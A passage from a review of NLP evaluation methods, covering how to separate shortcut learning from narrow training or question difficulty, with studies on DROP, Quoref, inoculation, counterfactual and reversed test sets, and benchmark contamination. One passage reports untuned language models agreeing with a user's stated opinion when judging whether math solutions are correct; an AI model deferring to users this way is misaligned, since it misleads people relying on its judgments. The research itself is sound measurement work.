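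For numerical questions, how many numbers a passage contains may matter more than its length. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave one model only the first five words of each question, it scored 30 F1 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 17 F1 on those with more than 23. With complete questions, its score showed no clear trend as the count of numbers rose. A model that guesses does better when it has fewer numbers to choose from, so a difference in passages could be mistaken for a difference in reasoning.

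The simplest way to match passages is to compare P and N questions about the same passage. DROP's development set has about 16 questions per passage, so most passages should have some of each. Subtracting the average N score from the average P score within each passage removes the effect of anything that makes the whole passage hard.

Passages can have a large effect on accuracy even when the question wording and answer type stay the same. Chen and colleagues trained NumNet+ on DROP, then tested it on 1,244 questions starting with "how many" that they took from English exams for Chinese students. It got 47% of the middle-school questions and 32% of the high-school questions right, compared with about 83% of DROP's number questions. They attribute the low scores to the lack of similar training data.

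Matching fails if the two parts have too little in common. If DROP's N has only 200 questions with numerical answers, the standard error of the score on them could reach 3.5 points. If it has none, no calculation can separate the effect of the wording from that of the answer type. Matching the test questions also doesn't help with an answer type missing from the training set.

### Moving one worker's questions into the training set

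Unlike matching, which needs a list of the properties that might matter, a method from Geva and colleagues' study of individual workers tests directly whether training on similar items helps. They used BERT-base and three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the inference dataset also called MultiNLI) | 402,517 | 380 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 |
| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) | 11,096 | 132 |

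First they checked whether a model scores higher when its input includes the ID of the worker who wrote the item. Adding the ID raised the score from 52.2 to 56.4 on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 on CommonsenseQA, and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A model could also often identify the most productive workers from their writing alone, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI.

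Geva and colleagues held out all the items written by one worker, trained on everyone else's, and compared the score with that of a random split of the same size. For the five most productive OpenBookQA workers, the score ranged from 13.5 points below the random split's to 8.2 points above it. When they held out groups of five less productive workers instead, the score was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups.

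A low score on a worker's items could still mean that the worker writes hard questions. The swap experiment tested this for each of the five most productive workers by replacing some training items with 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's test items.

Training on a few more of these items should raise the score if they are only unfamiliar, but shouldn't help much if they are hard in themselves. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the score rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five workers. The busiest OpenBookQA worker wrote 24% of the dataset, so 10% of that person's items was about 130 questions, compared with only 36 for the fifth busiest.

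On MNLI, the scores hardly changed. Geva and colleagues conclude that differences between MNLI workers mostly reflect how difficult their items are. They also suggest that a model trained on MNLI may already be less sensitive to one person's style, because the dataset is far larger and its items are spread more evenly across workers. This second explanation makes an unchanged score weaker evidence than a rise.

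The rise also occurred for workers whose questions had not been especially hard for the model, so it can't just be the reversal of an earlier drop. Some of it could come from shared subject matter, since one person's questions may have topics in common as well as style.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Retraining a model for every mixture is expensive. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, start from a model that has already been trained and continue its training for a short time on a few of the items it finds hard. They call this inoculation, and afterwards they test the model on both the original and the hard items. They distinguish three outcomes:

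- **The gap closes.** The model does well on the hard items and keeps its score on the original ones, so the original training data probably lacked variety.
- **Nothing changes.** The model can't adapt even after seeing examples, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- **The original score falls.** The two sets conflict in some way, for example because different labels are common in each.

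They tried this with two inference models, ESIM and a simpler one, and two reading models, BiDAF and QANet. All four are older than the models Parmar and colleagues used.

| Hard items | What is different about them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of ESIM's gap, and its original score held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Same as for word overlap |
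| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change, though ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | 100 examples closed ESIM's gap, but its original score fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap, but its original score fell by 7% |

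The hundred word-overlap examples are less than 0.03% of the original training set. The models can hardly have learned a new language skill from so few, so they probably just learned to ignore a meaningless phrase. On the spelling errors, even a version of ESIM that processed words letter by letter didn't improve much.

The numerical result is less impressive than it looks because of how the dataset was made. Three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of its items. For example, 35% of the items contain "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". A model can learn this pattern from 100 examples without doing any arithmetic.

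Something similar may happen with Adversarial SQuAD, where the misleading sentence always comes last and a model can learn to skip it. Chen and Tanrikulu tested this by shuffling the sentences in each passage. After training on 700 examples in the usual order, their model gained 10.3 F1 points on passages in that order but only 4.9 on the shuffled ones. About half of the improvement seems to depend on where the misleading sentence appears. They don't mention removing the 700 examples from the test set of 1,787, so both gains may also include some memorization.

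Inoculation is much less informative when most of the hard items have the same label. Liu and colleagues mention a dataset in which every item is a contradiction. A model trained on it will learn to answer "contradiction" every time, which gives it a perfect score on that dataset and ruins its score on the original one.

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) offers a less obvious case. It tested a RoBERTa model on statements about tables, some of them edited so that the correct label changed. The model got 51% of the edited statements right. Training on 100 edited examples raised that to 58%, but accuracy on the standard test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. None of the edited examples were neutral, and on a sample of the original statements that excluded neutral ones, accuracy fell by less than a point. If a third of the test set is neutral, accuracy on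 that third must have dropped by about 20 points. Most of the overall drop therefore probably came from the missing label rather than from any conflict between the edited and original statements.

### A procedure for the pattern-free questions

The same two methods work for the split test, with N taking the place of the unfamiliar worker's items or the hard dataset. A researcher could proceed as follows:

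1. Train a model on the pattern-bearing examples and score it on both parts of the test set.
2. Draw sets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 questions from the pattern-free *training* examples, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Keep the answer types in the same proportions as in N.
3. Continue training a fresh copy of the model on each set. Stop when its score on held-out pattern-bearing questions has stopped improving for several rounds.
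4. As a control, give other copies the same amount of extra training on pattern-bearing questions that were kept out of step 1.
5. Score every copy on P and N, and list the scores by answer type.
6. If the result is unclear, retrain from the beginning with some pattern-bearing examples swapped for pattern-free ones, as Geva and colleagues did. This keeps the size of the training set constant and avoids any effect of the order in which the model sees the examples.

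| Score on N | Score on P | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the level of full training | Stays the same | The first training set was too narrow, and the questions aren't especially hard |
| Rises only for answer types in the small set | Stays the same | The model lacked training in giving those types of answer |
| Hardly changes | Stays the same | The questions are hard for this model, or it needs many more examples |
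| Rises | Falls | The two parts reward different habits, or the small set has an unbalanced mix of answers |
| Rises equally in the control | Any | The model needed more training of any kind |

If 100 pattern-free questions are enough to close DROP's gap, the model could probably already find names in a passage and only had to learn when to give them. If it takes 20,000, the model may have learned to find names from those questions. The published experiment can't distinguish these cases because it added all 28,987 pattern-free examples at once.

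On Quoref, T5-base's gap remained large even after full training. A few hundred examples probably wouldn't close it, so difficulty is the more promising explanation there.

A model that adapts quickly to N could still have used a shortcut on the questions with the pattern. Checking for this requires other methods, such as adding the pattern to a question or removing it.

### Scores from people and from untuned models

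All these methods measure difficulty using a model trained on the dataset, whereas human scores provide an independent measure. On DROP, Dua and colleagues answered 560 test questions themselves and scored 96.4 F1, but they don't report separate scores for different kinds of question. A researcher could have people answer 200 questions with the pattern and 200 without it. If they score around 95, the gap between the two sets will have a margin of error of about ±4 points, which is small enough to detect a serious difference.

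Some datasets already contain the answers needed to measure how often people agree on P and on N. Dua and colleagues, for example, collected at least two extra answers for every development and test question. They report agreement by answer type, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.81 for numbers, 0.65 for dates and 0.62 for spans. Some of the disagreement about spans may only be about how much of a phrase to include.

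However, the same questions aren't always hard for both people and models. People agreed most on numeric answers, yet Hu and colleagues' baseline did much worse on these (64.0 F1) than on single spans (80.6). Human scores are therefore better for finding ambiguous or faulty questions than for predicting how a model will do.

Another comparison is to test a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the dataset. If it scores 15 points lower on N than on P, a similar gap after pattern-only training isn't evidence that the training caused it. If its scores are about equal, difficulty becomes a less likely explanation. The model has to be able to answer from instructions alone, which rules out NumNet+, because its output components don't work until they have been trained. The instructions should specify the form of the answer so that the model doesn't lose points for writing a full sentence.

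The result still doesn't measure difficulty alone, because the model's pre-training text may have contained many more questions of one kind, or even the test questions themselves. It's best to use several models and check whether they do badly on the same questions.

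## Telling a shortcut from narrow training

Suppose a researcher has ruled out chance and shown that the pattern-free questions aren't harder. It is tempting to conclude that the model learned a template. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. After pattern-only training, the model scores higher on P than on N.
2. The difference is too large to be chance.
3. The questions in N are no harder than those in P.
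4. So the model's success depends on something that P has and N lacks.
5. So the model answers the questions in P with a shortcut.

The last step, step 5, is the weak one. It is about how the model gets its right answers on P, but a low score on N only shows what the model can't do on N. A student who has practiced only long division will fail a test on fractions but may still understand division.

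Step 5 is true only if some rule can use a cue to find the right answers in P without doing the task. On Quoref, the opening "What is the name" doesn't identify the right name, so the cue has to be something in the paragraph, such as which name comes first. A test for a shortcut therefore has to examine how the model chooses among the names, which comparing P with N doesn't do.

### What a cue can give away

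Cues differ in how much they reveal:

- **The answer itself.** In SNLI, "nobody" in the second sentence usually means that the label is "contradiction".
- **The kind of answer.** "What is the name" calls for a name, and "how many" calls for a number. The model still has to find the right one.
- **Nothing extra.** "How long did the game last?" and "For how much time did the game last?" ask for the same thing. A model may do better on the more familiar wording, but the wording doesn't help it guess.

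If a passage contains only one candidate of the kind needed, a model can find the answer just by knowing what kind to look for. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which the question is when a magazine first came out. The passage contains only one date, September 1876, so a model can answer by looking for a date and ignoring the rest of the question.

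This suggests an easy check for Quoref: grouping the questions that have the pattern by how many names the paragraph contains. A model that used only the opening would be right about half the time with two names and a fifth of the time with five. If its score hardly falls as the number of names increases, it must be using more than the opening.

### Tribunal rulings that reveal their outcome

The clearest contrast with Quoref is a dataset in which some texts contain the answer. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 33,158 claims decided by UK employment tribunals, such as claims of unfair dismissal. Their models were given a few words describing each claim and a short summary of the facts, and had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result.

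The summaries come from written decisions, so some contain phrases that hint at the result, such as "claimant failed to". Two legal experts checked the 1,128 test claims for such hints. They marked 289 as leaking the outcome, counting any claim that at least one of them flagged. The researchers then compared scores on those claims with scores on the rest.

All but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better on the leaky claims. The exception used only single words, and its gap was −0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Watson and colleagues suggest that it couldn't detect phrases such as "judgment for claimant", whose words reveal the result only in combination. This makes the other classifiers' gaps stronger evidence of a shortcut, because if the leaky claims were simply easier, the single-word model should have done better on them too.

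They also tested the cue directly, using a model that counts three-word phrases. Another language model, DeepSeek, flagged 200 of that model's 5,000 phrases as likely giveaways. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the model identifies each of the three outcomes.

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| All in training, giveaways removed from the test | 60.9 |
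| Giveaways removed before training | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |

The 200 giveaway phrases were enough to beat law PhD students, who saw the same summaries and scored about 51. But the full model lost 1.4 points without them, and retraining recovered about half of that. Even this loss may be partly chance, because a single score on 1,128 claims has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, though testing on the same claims both times reduces the uncertainty. The model can use the shortcut, but most of its score doesn't depend on these phrases. Comparing scores on leaky and clean claims could not have shown this.

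The list of giveaways is rough. A law professor checked 30 of the phrases and agreed with DeepSeek on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which anyone would know before the ruling. Wrongly flagged phrases make the giveaways' effect look larger than it is, while any giveaways DeepSeek missed would make the 1.4-point loss an underestimate.

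### Three tests and what they predict

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two ways of editing a test item. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, and a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should. Take this question about the Byzantine game:

- Original: What is the name of the emperor who was injured while playing tzykanion? (Alexios I Komnenos)
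- Pattern removed, same meaning: Which emperor was injured while playing tzykanion? (Alexios I Komnenos)
- Pattern kept, new meaning: What is the name of the emperor who excelled at tzykanion? (Basil I)

A model that always picks the emperor mentioned first will give the same name all three times.

The third test compares whole test sets. In a matched set, the suspected cue points to the right answer as often as it did in training. In a balanced set, it is unrelated to the right answer, and in a reversed set, it usually points to a wrong one. The cue here could be that a name is mentioned first in the paragraph. The right answer would then usually be the first name in the matched set and a later name in the reversed set. The opening "What is the name" can't be the cue, because it doesn't point to any particular answer.

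Each explanation of the gap predicts a different set of results for a model after pattern-only training:

| Explanation | Remove the pattern, same meaning | Keep the pattern, new meaning | Reverse the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening triggers a rule such as "pick the first name" | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls, perhaps below guessing |
| The model uses such a rule for every question | Little change | Score falls | Score falls, perhaps below guessing |
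| Narrow training: other wordings are unfamiliar | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Narrow training: other kinds of answer are missing | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The questions in N are harder | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing the pattern is the easiest test to run, but it can't show whether a model relied on a shortcut or struggled with unfamiliar wording, because either would lower the score. Changing the meaning while keeping the pattern can distinguish the two, because a model that has learned the task from narrow data should handle a new question that looks just like its training data.

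Scoring pairs as well as single questions helps. If a model answers both questions about tzykanion with the same name, it gets one of them right. Over many such pairs, its accuracy is 50% on single questions but zero on pairs, because it never gets both questions in a pair right.

The last two explanations lead to the same predictions in all three tests, so telling them apart still requires the methods for measuring difficulty. Adding the pattern to a pattern-free question can also help. For example, "Which emperor excelled at tzykanion?" becomes "What is the name of the emperor who excelled at tzykanion?" If the score rises, the old wording was a problem, and if it stays low, the question is hard for some other reason.

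### Replacing "like" in the movie conversations

Hansen and Søgaard ran the first of these tests on CCPE-M, the movie conversations whose guidelines were full of the word "like". Their models had to decide whether a sentence expresses a preference and, if so, whether it is for a movie, a genre, a person or something else. The word "like" suggests that there is a preference, but not what the preference is for.

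They replaced the verb "like" 219 times in the 1,033 test sentences. They also made a more varied training set by replacing 401 uses with six phrases from a thesaurus, such as "get a kick out of". None of the six overlapped with the phrases in the test. BERT's F1 scores were:

| Test sentences | Original training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.07 | 78.73 |
| "love" | 78.82 | 78.87 |
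| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.03 | 77.42 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.37 | 76.93 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.76 | 78.24 |
| Comments from Reddit | 65.86 | 67.45 |

The largest drop from rewording is 5.3 points. The edits affect at most 21% of the sentences, so the drop within those sentences must be much larger, around 25 points if F1 behaves like a simple average. The same calculation gives about 1 point for "love".

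That difference is hard to explain if the models depended on the word "like". Both did almost as well when a common verb replaced it, and did worse with long and unusual wording. BERT may have learned from its pre-training text that "love" and "like" are similar, but that can't explain the result for the second model, a BiLSTM, which had no pre-training and lost only 0.4 points. Both models probably also saw "love" in the training conversations.

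The long phrases also change more than the wording. Someone can be incredibly affected by a movie they hated. "Have as my all time favorite movie" adds the word "movie", which could push a model toward the wrong label when the sentence is about a genre. Some of the edited sentences are ungrammatical, as Hansen and Søgaard acknowledge.

More varied training cut the 5.3-point drop to 0.5, even though the test phrase was not in the training data. One would expect this result from narrow training. The original data had too few ways of expressing a preference, and 401 replacements were enough for BERT to handle a new one.

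On Reddit, by contrast, the score was 13.2 points lower than on the original test set, and varied training recovered only 1.6 of those points. On 211 sentences, that is about three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Hansen and Søgaard say that guideline bias explains part of the drop, but their data support only a small part.

A different mix of labels could also explain the drop in accuracy. About 53% of the CCPE-M test sentences express no preference, compared with 28% of the Reddit sentences. If a model correctly labeled 90% of the no-preference sentences and 70% of the rest (both invented figures), its accuracy would fall from about 81% on CCPE-M to 76% on Reddit, even if the change in wording had no effect.

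Hansen and Søgaard didn't run the opposite test, in which "like" stays and the meaning changes. "I'd like to finish now," for example, expresses no preference about movies. If BERT labeled many such sentences as preferences, that would be much better evidence of a shortcut than any of the scores in the table.

### Which kind of question a model learns first

Lai and colleagues studied how easy questions affect what a model learns from hard ones. They made two versions of each question they took from SQuAD. In the challenging version, the passage has several candidate answers of the right type, and the model has to recognize a paraphrase to choose among them. In the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences with the wrong candidates. For example, the passage for "When did Luther graduate?" contains two years, one for entering the university and one for receiving a master's degree, and the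 shortcut version keeps only the second.

Lai and colleagues checked a small sample by hand. The shortcut worked for 36 of 40 shortcut versions, and 30 of 36 challenging versions required recognizing the paraphrase. These counts include examples from a second dataset, in which the shortcut was to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

They then trained BERT and an older model, BiDAF, on mixtures containing 0% to 90% shortcut versions. On the challenging questions, BiDAF's F1 fell from 69 with no shortcut versions in training to 55 with 90%. Its score on the shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT's scores on the challenging questions also fell substantially.

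Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions keeps models from learning the harder skill. But every shortcut question in the training set replaces a challenging one. With about 6,300 training questions, a 90% share leaves only about 630 challenging ones, so the model also had far less material for learning the skill. The study lacks a control model trained on those 630 questions alone. The shortcut questions did harm if that model would score clearly higher than the one trained on the full set, which scored about 55, but not if it would score about the same.

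Learning speed is better evidence. When trained on each kind of question separately, BERT reached an F1 of 90 after 250 training steps on the shortcut questions and 350 on the challenging ones. It also needed less capacity for the shortcut questions, where it could reach 91 with only 96 units in its last layer switched on, compared with 384 for the challenging ones.

When the training set mixed shortcut and challenging questions, the models' scores rose much faster on the shortcut ones. With 10% shortcut questions, BiDAF's gap between the two kinds peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as it improved on the challenging ones. With 90%, its score on the challenging questions hardly changed over the next 800 steps. This is probably because training changes a model in response to its errors, and once a simple rule answers nine questions in ten, few errors remain to make the model learn anything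 else.

The size of a gap is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut. The gap here was 24 points even though nine tenths of that training set required real paraphrasing. A passage with only one candidate is easier for any reader, including one who understands most of it.

### Matched, balanced and reversed test sets

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights on all three kinds of test set. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct. Each solution came with the user's opinion of it. In training, "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. In the other task, the models decided from a short biography whether the person was an attorney or a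 paralegal. In training, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

All three test sets used the same solutions and biographies and differed only in the opinion or the person's gender. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one (or a random paralegal above a random attorney). Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the ranking is mostly backwards.

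| Task and training | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, trained with the cue | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Math, trained on balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |
| Math, no fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Occupation, trained with the cue | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, trained on balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |

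A score of 0.077 is strong evidence of a shortcut. A model that had merely failed to learn the task would guess and score around 0.5. To score so far below that, this model must be following a cue that points to the wrong answer, and the opinion is the only thing that changed.

The rows without fine-tuning show where the shortcut came from. In the math task, the models already agreed with the user's opinion before fine-tuning, so the biased training data can't be the main cause. In the occupation task, gender had a small effect until fine-tuning on biased data made it large. Without the untuned models for comparison, a researcher would have explained both results the same way.

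Matton and colleagues also ran a form of invariance test. They gave the fine-tuned models every version of each item, such as the same biography written about a man and about a woman, and averaged the answers. On the reversed occupation set, this raised the score from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as for models trained on balanced data. These models had learned both the task and the shortcut. For math, the averaged answers scored only 0.676, compared with 0.791 after balanced training, so the biased data seem to have left the models worse at judging the solutions themselves.

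A balanced test set alone can miss a shortcut. Suppose a model gets 95% of items right when the cue helps and 55% when it misleads. If the cue helps in a share m of the items, then

accuracy = m × 95 + (1 − m) × 55

This gives 93% on a matched set with m = 0.95, 75% on a balanced set and 57% on a reversed set with m = 0.05. A model that ignores the cue and is right 75% of the time gets the same score on the balanced set. Researchers who report accuracy separately for helpful and misleading cues don't need to build three test sets, because the formula gives all three scores from those two accuracies.

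In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, 95% of which showed either a man with the condition or a woman without it. The model's AUROC was 79 (out of 100) on the dataset's original test set, 79 on a balanced one and 46 on one where the link between sex and the condition was reversed. The first two scores alone would have given little reason to suspect that the model was using the patient's sex.

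Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change how the model uses them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) took each training example that fit the shortcut and blended the model's internal representation of it with that of an example that had the same label but didn't fit the shortcut. With ordinary training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84.9% on the usual questions and 62.4% on a test set where the shortcuts tend to fail. With blending, it scored 84.6% and 75.6%.

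The 13-point improvement needed no new examples, so at least that part of the original failure came from ordinary training making poor use of information already in the training set. For Quoref, the equivalent would be to give more weight to questions that have the pattern but whose answer is *not* the most prominent name. Reweighting can't supply a kind of answer that the training set lacks, so it wouldn't fix DROP's pattern-only model.

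### Does every predictive word count as spurious?

All these tests assume that one can say which cues a model ought to ignore, and researchers disagree about that. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view. For tasks that require understanding language, they argue, no single word should reveal anything about the label. With two labels, each should be equally likely given any word:

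p(label | word) = 1/2

"Amazing" is more common in positive movie reviews, but a fluent reader knows that it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. Some researchers argue that testing whether a model understands reviews requires test data on which it can't succeed by spotting "amazing".

Gardner and colleagues also model how bias gets into a dataset. Suppose people discard a share r of the negative examples that contain "amazing" and write something else instead. Of the remaining examples with the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) is positive, which is two thirds if r is a half. Collecting more data from the same people leaves that share unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. Adding more writers doesn't remove a bias that they all picked up from the same instructions, and the paper mentions the patterns in DROP and ROPES as examples.

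By this standard, nearly every common word in a large dataset is suspect. If a word occurs 10,000 times, the standard error of the share of those occurrences with a given label is half a percentage point, so a share of 52% is four standard errors from 50%. In SNLI, the words "for" and "to" had the strongest statistical link to the neutral label.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that predicting the label is different from affecting it. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change whether the review is positive. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain "isn't", the word predicts nothing by itself, but deleting it can reverse the meaning. Counting words would flag "pizza" and miss "isn't". Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful cues requires knowledge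 of the task.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction and argues that in language tasks, the label more often depends on the suspicious word. A model that learned to ignore such words would get worse at the task.

Removing every predictive cue from the data doesn't work either. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a four-phrase training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorize the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean giving each one both labels equally often, which would leave nothing to learn. They add that some defaults are worth learning. For example, someone who asks who the US president is, with no further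 context, presumably means the current one.

Gardner and colleagues' analysis is still useful for building edited test sets because it suggests that about half of the edits should change the answer and half should leave it alone. Otherwise, the edits can introduce new cues. In one set of edited yes-or-no questions, the answer changed about 43% of the time for a typical word, and nearly all the predictive words disappeared. In a set of edited movie reviews, every edit changed the label, and predictive words were about as common as before. Gardner and colleagues point out that real edits don't meet the assumptions behind the mathematical result, but the result is a good reason to use rewordings and changes of meaning in roughly equal numbers.

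Eisenstein's distinction fits "What is the name" better than a blanket rule does, because the opening is a particular wording that also specifies what is being asked for. Replacing "What is the name of the emperor who" with "Which emperor" shouldn't change the answer, so a model shouldn't depend on the exact words. Replacing it with "Where did the emperor" should change the answer, so a model has to respond to the change. The split into P and N often changes the wording and the request together, so we can't tell from a gap between P and N which one the model is responding to.

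## Running the test on current large language models

Pattern-only training controls the wording a model sees during fine-tuning, but not the wording it saw before. This limited the experiments with T5 and BART, and it matters much more for current models, which have been trained on questions of almost every form. Some developers add such questions to the pre-training text. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn millions of queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and instruction datasets into about 18 million templates, which a model then fills in with content from ordinary documents. A model trained on such text has almost certainly seen "What is the name of" and most of its alternatives, so "pattern-free" can describe only the last stage of its training.

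### Test questions the model has already read

The pre-training text may also contain the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this in four base models, which have been through pre-training only. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out *other* questions from the same test set. An item counted as leaked only if the question, its context or options, and the reference answer all matched.

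ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while the other three models reproduced 0.8% to 5.1%. All four models reproduced 1.9% to 3.3% of DROP and none of PIQA. These figures are minimums, because a model can have memorized an item without reproducing it word for word.

The paper proposes a corrected score that counts every leaked item as wrong. This lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and drops it from first place to last. But this correction would be bad for the split test. If 10% of P and 2% of N had leaked, it could take 10 points off one score and 2 off the other, distorting the gap. It's better to remove the leaked items from both parts and report how many were removed from each.

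Neither removing copies of test items from the training data nor splitting the data at random removes patterns that the training and test items share. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports a search through more than 6 million fine-tuning examples that found no exact copies of its test questions, but a search for exact copies can't detect an opening that training examples and test questions share.

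### Learning the task or learning the answer format

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and later training mostly teaches it which format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough for this later training. But *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that the hypothesis is loosely defined, and that critics have found many tasks on which scores keep rising with much more training.

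Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a 7-billion-parameter math model. In published results, fine-tuned versions of it scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models on the test's format, and the difference almost disappeared. One exception, a version trained on a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead.

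Their extra training uses one question with its answer, then the test questions without answers. For each test question, it rewards the answer the model gives in most of its attempts. In a split test, this second step would have to leave out the questions in N, or the model would practice on the wording that pattern-only training is supposed to withhold.

The earlier check with an untuned model is most useful when it is the same model before and after fine-tuning, scored separately on each part:

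change in gap = [after(P) − before(P)] − [after(N) − before(N)]

Here is an invented example:

| Model | P | N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| After pattern-only training | 84 | 70 | 14 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap by only 2 points, from 12 to 14, which the second row alone doesn't show. It also raised the score on N by 20 points, so most of what the model learned applied to other wordings too. The model may have learned only to give short answers, which F1 rewards. To check this, researchers can first train it on a few hundred questions with varied openings from another dataset that has the same answer format, then use its score after that training as the "before" score.

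Two of the earlier comparisons also remain useful. Researchers can fine-tune copies of the same pre-trained model on pattern-only and mixed training sets of equal size, so any difference between the copies on N must come from the fine-tuning or from chance. They can also reword a single question, although the model may have memorized the original version. A small gap after pattern-only training doesn't show that the fine-tuning data were varied, because pre-training may have supplied what they lacked.

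### Sentence templates tied to subject areas

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies a more abstract kind of pattern. Its templates are sequences of parts of speech, such as verb, adverb, verb, so two sentences can share a template without sharing many words.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. Each example linked two names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and the model had to supply the second. The pairs covered 17 kinds of fact, such as country, occupation and genre, and each of these areas had its own template. The sentences were deliberately vague, so that words such as "located in" would not reveal the area. These are the versions for the country area, where X stands for the first name:

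| Wording | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Nonsense | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between X and … |

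The first four share a template, and the paraphrase does not follow it. In the tests across areas, the pair of names stayed the same, but the sentence came from another area. For example, the model might get "Paris" in the sentence for genres, and "France" still counted as the right answer.

The table shows the share of correct answers within and across areas for the Instruct models, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

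| Wording | 1B within | 1B across | 7B within | 7B across | 13B within | 13B across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The base versions gave similar results, with drops of 0.45 to 0.57 across areas on exact wording.

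Replacing words with antonyms reverses the sentence's meaning, so a model that relied on meaning should become less likely to answer "France". The 7B model's score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, which suggests that it was responding to something the original and antonym versions share. Shaib and colleagues conclude that this is the template.

I think this is only partly right. In the country example, the antonyms cancel out, because to "lack" a "detachment" is to be attached, so "France" is still a sensible answer. The antonym sentence also keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the nonsense sentence keeps only "to". If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, the nonsense sentences should also have scored high, but within areas they scored at most 0.24. The models probably relied on both structure and familiar small words.

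Memorizing the pairs of names could explain part of the result, since the 7B model gave the expected name about half the time even with the wrong area's sentence. It can't explain all of it. If the models had only memorized the pairs, "Paris" should lead to "France" in any sentence, but the 7B model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 across areas, and scores on nonsense were low. Scores from before fine-tuning would help, because OLMo-2 surely already knew that Paris is in France, but the tables include only the scores afterwards.

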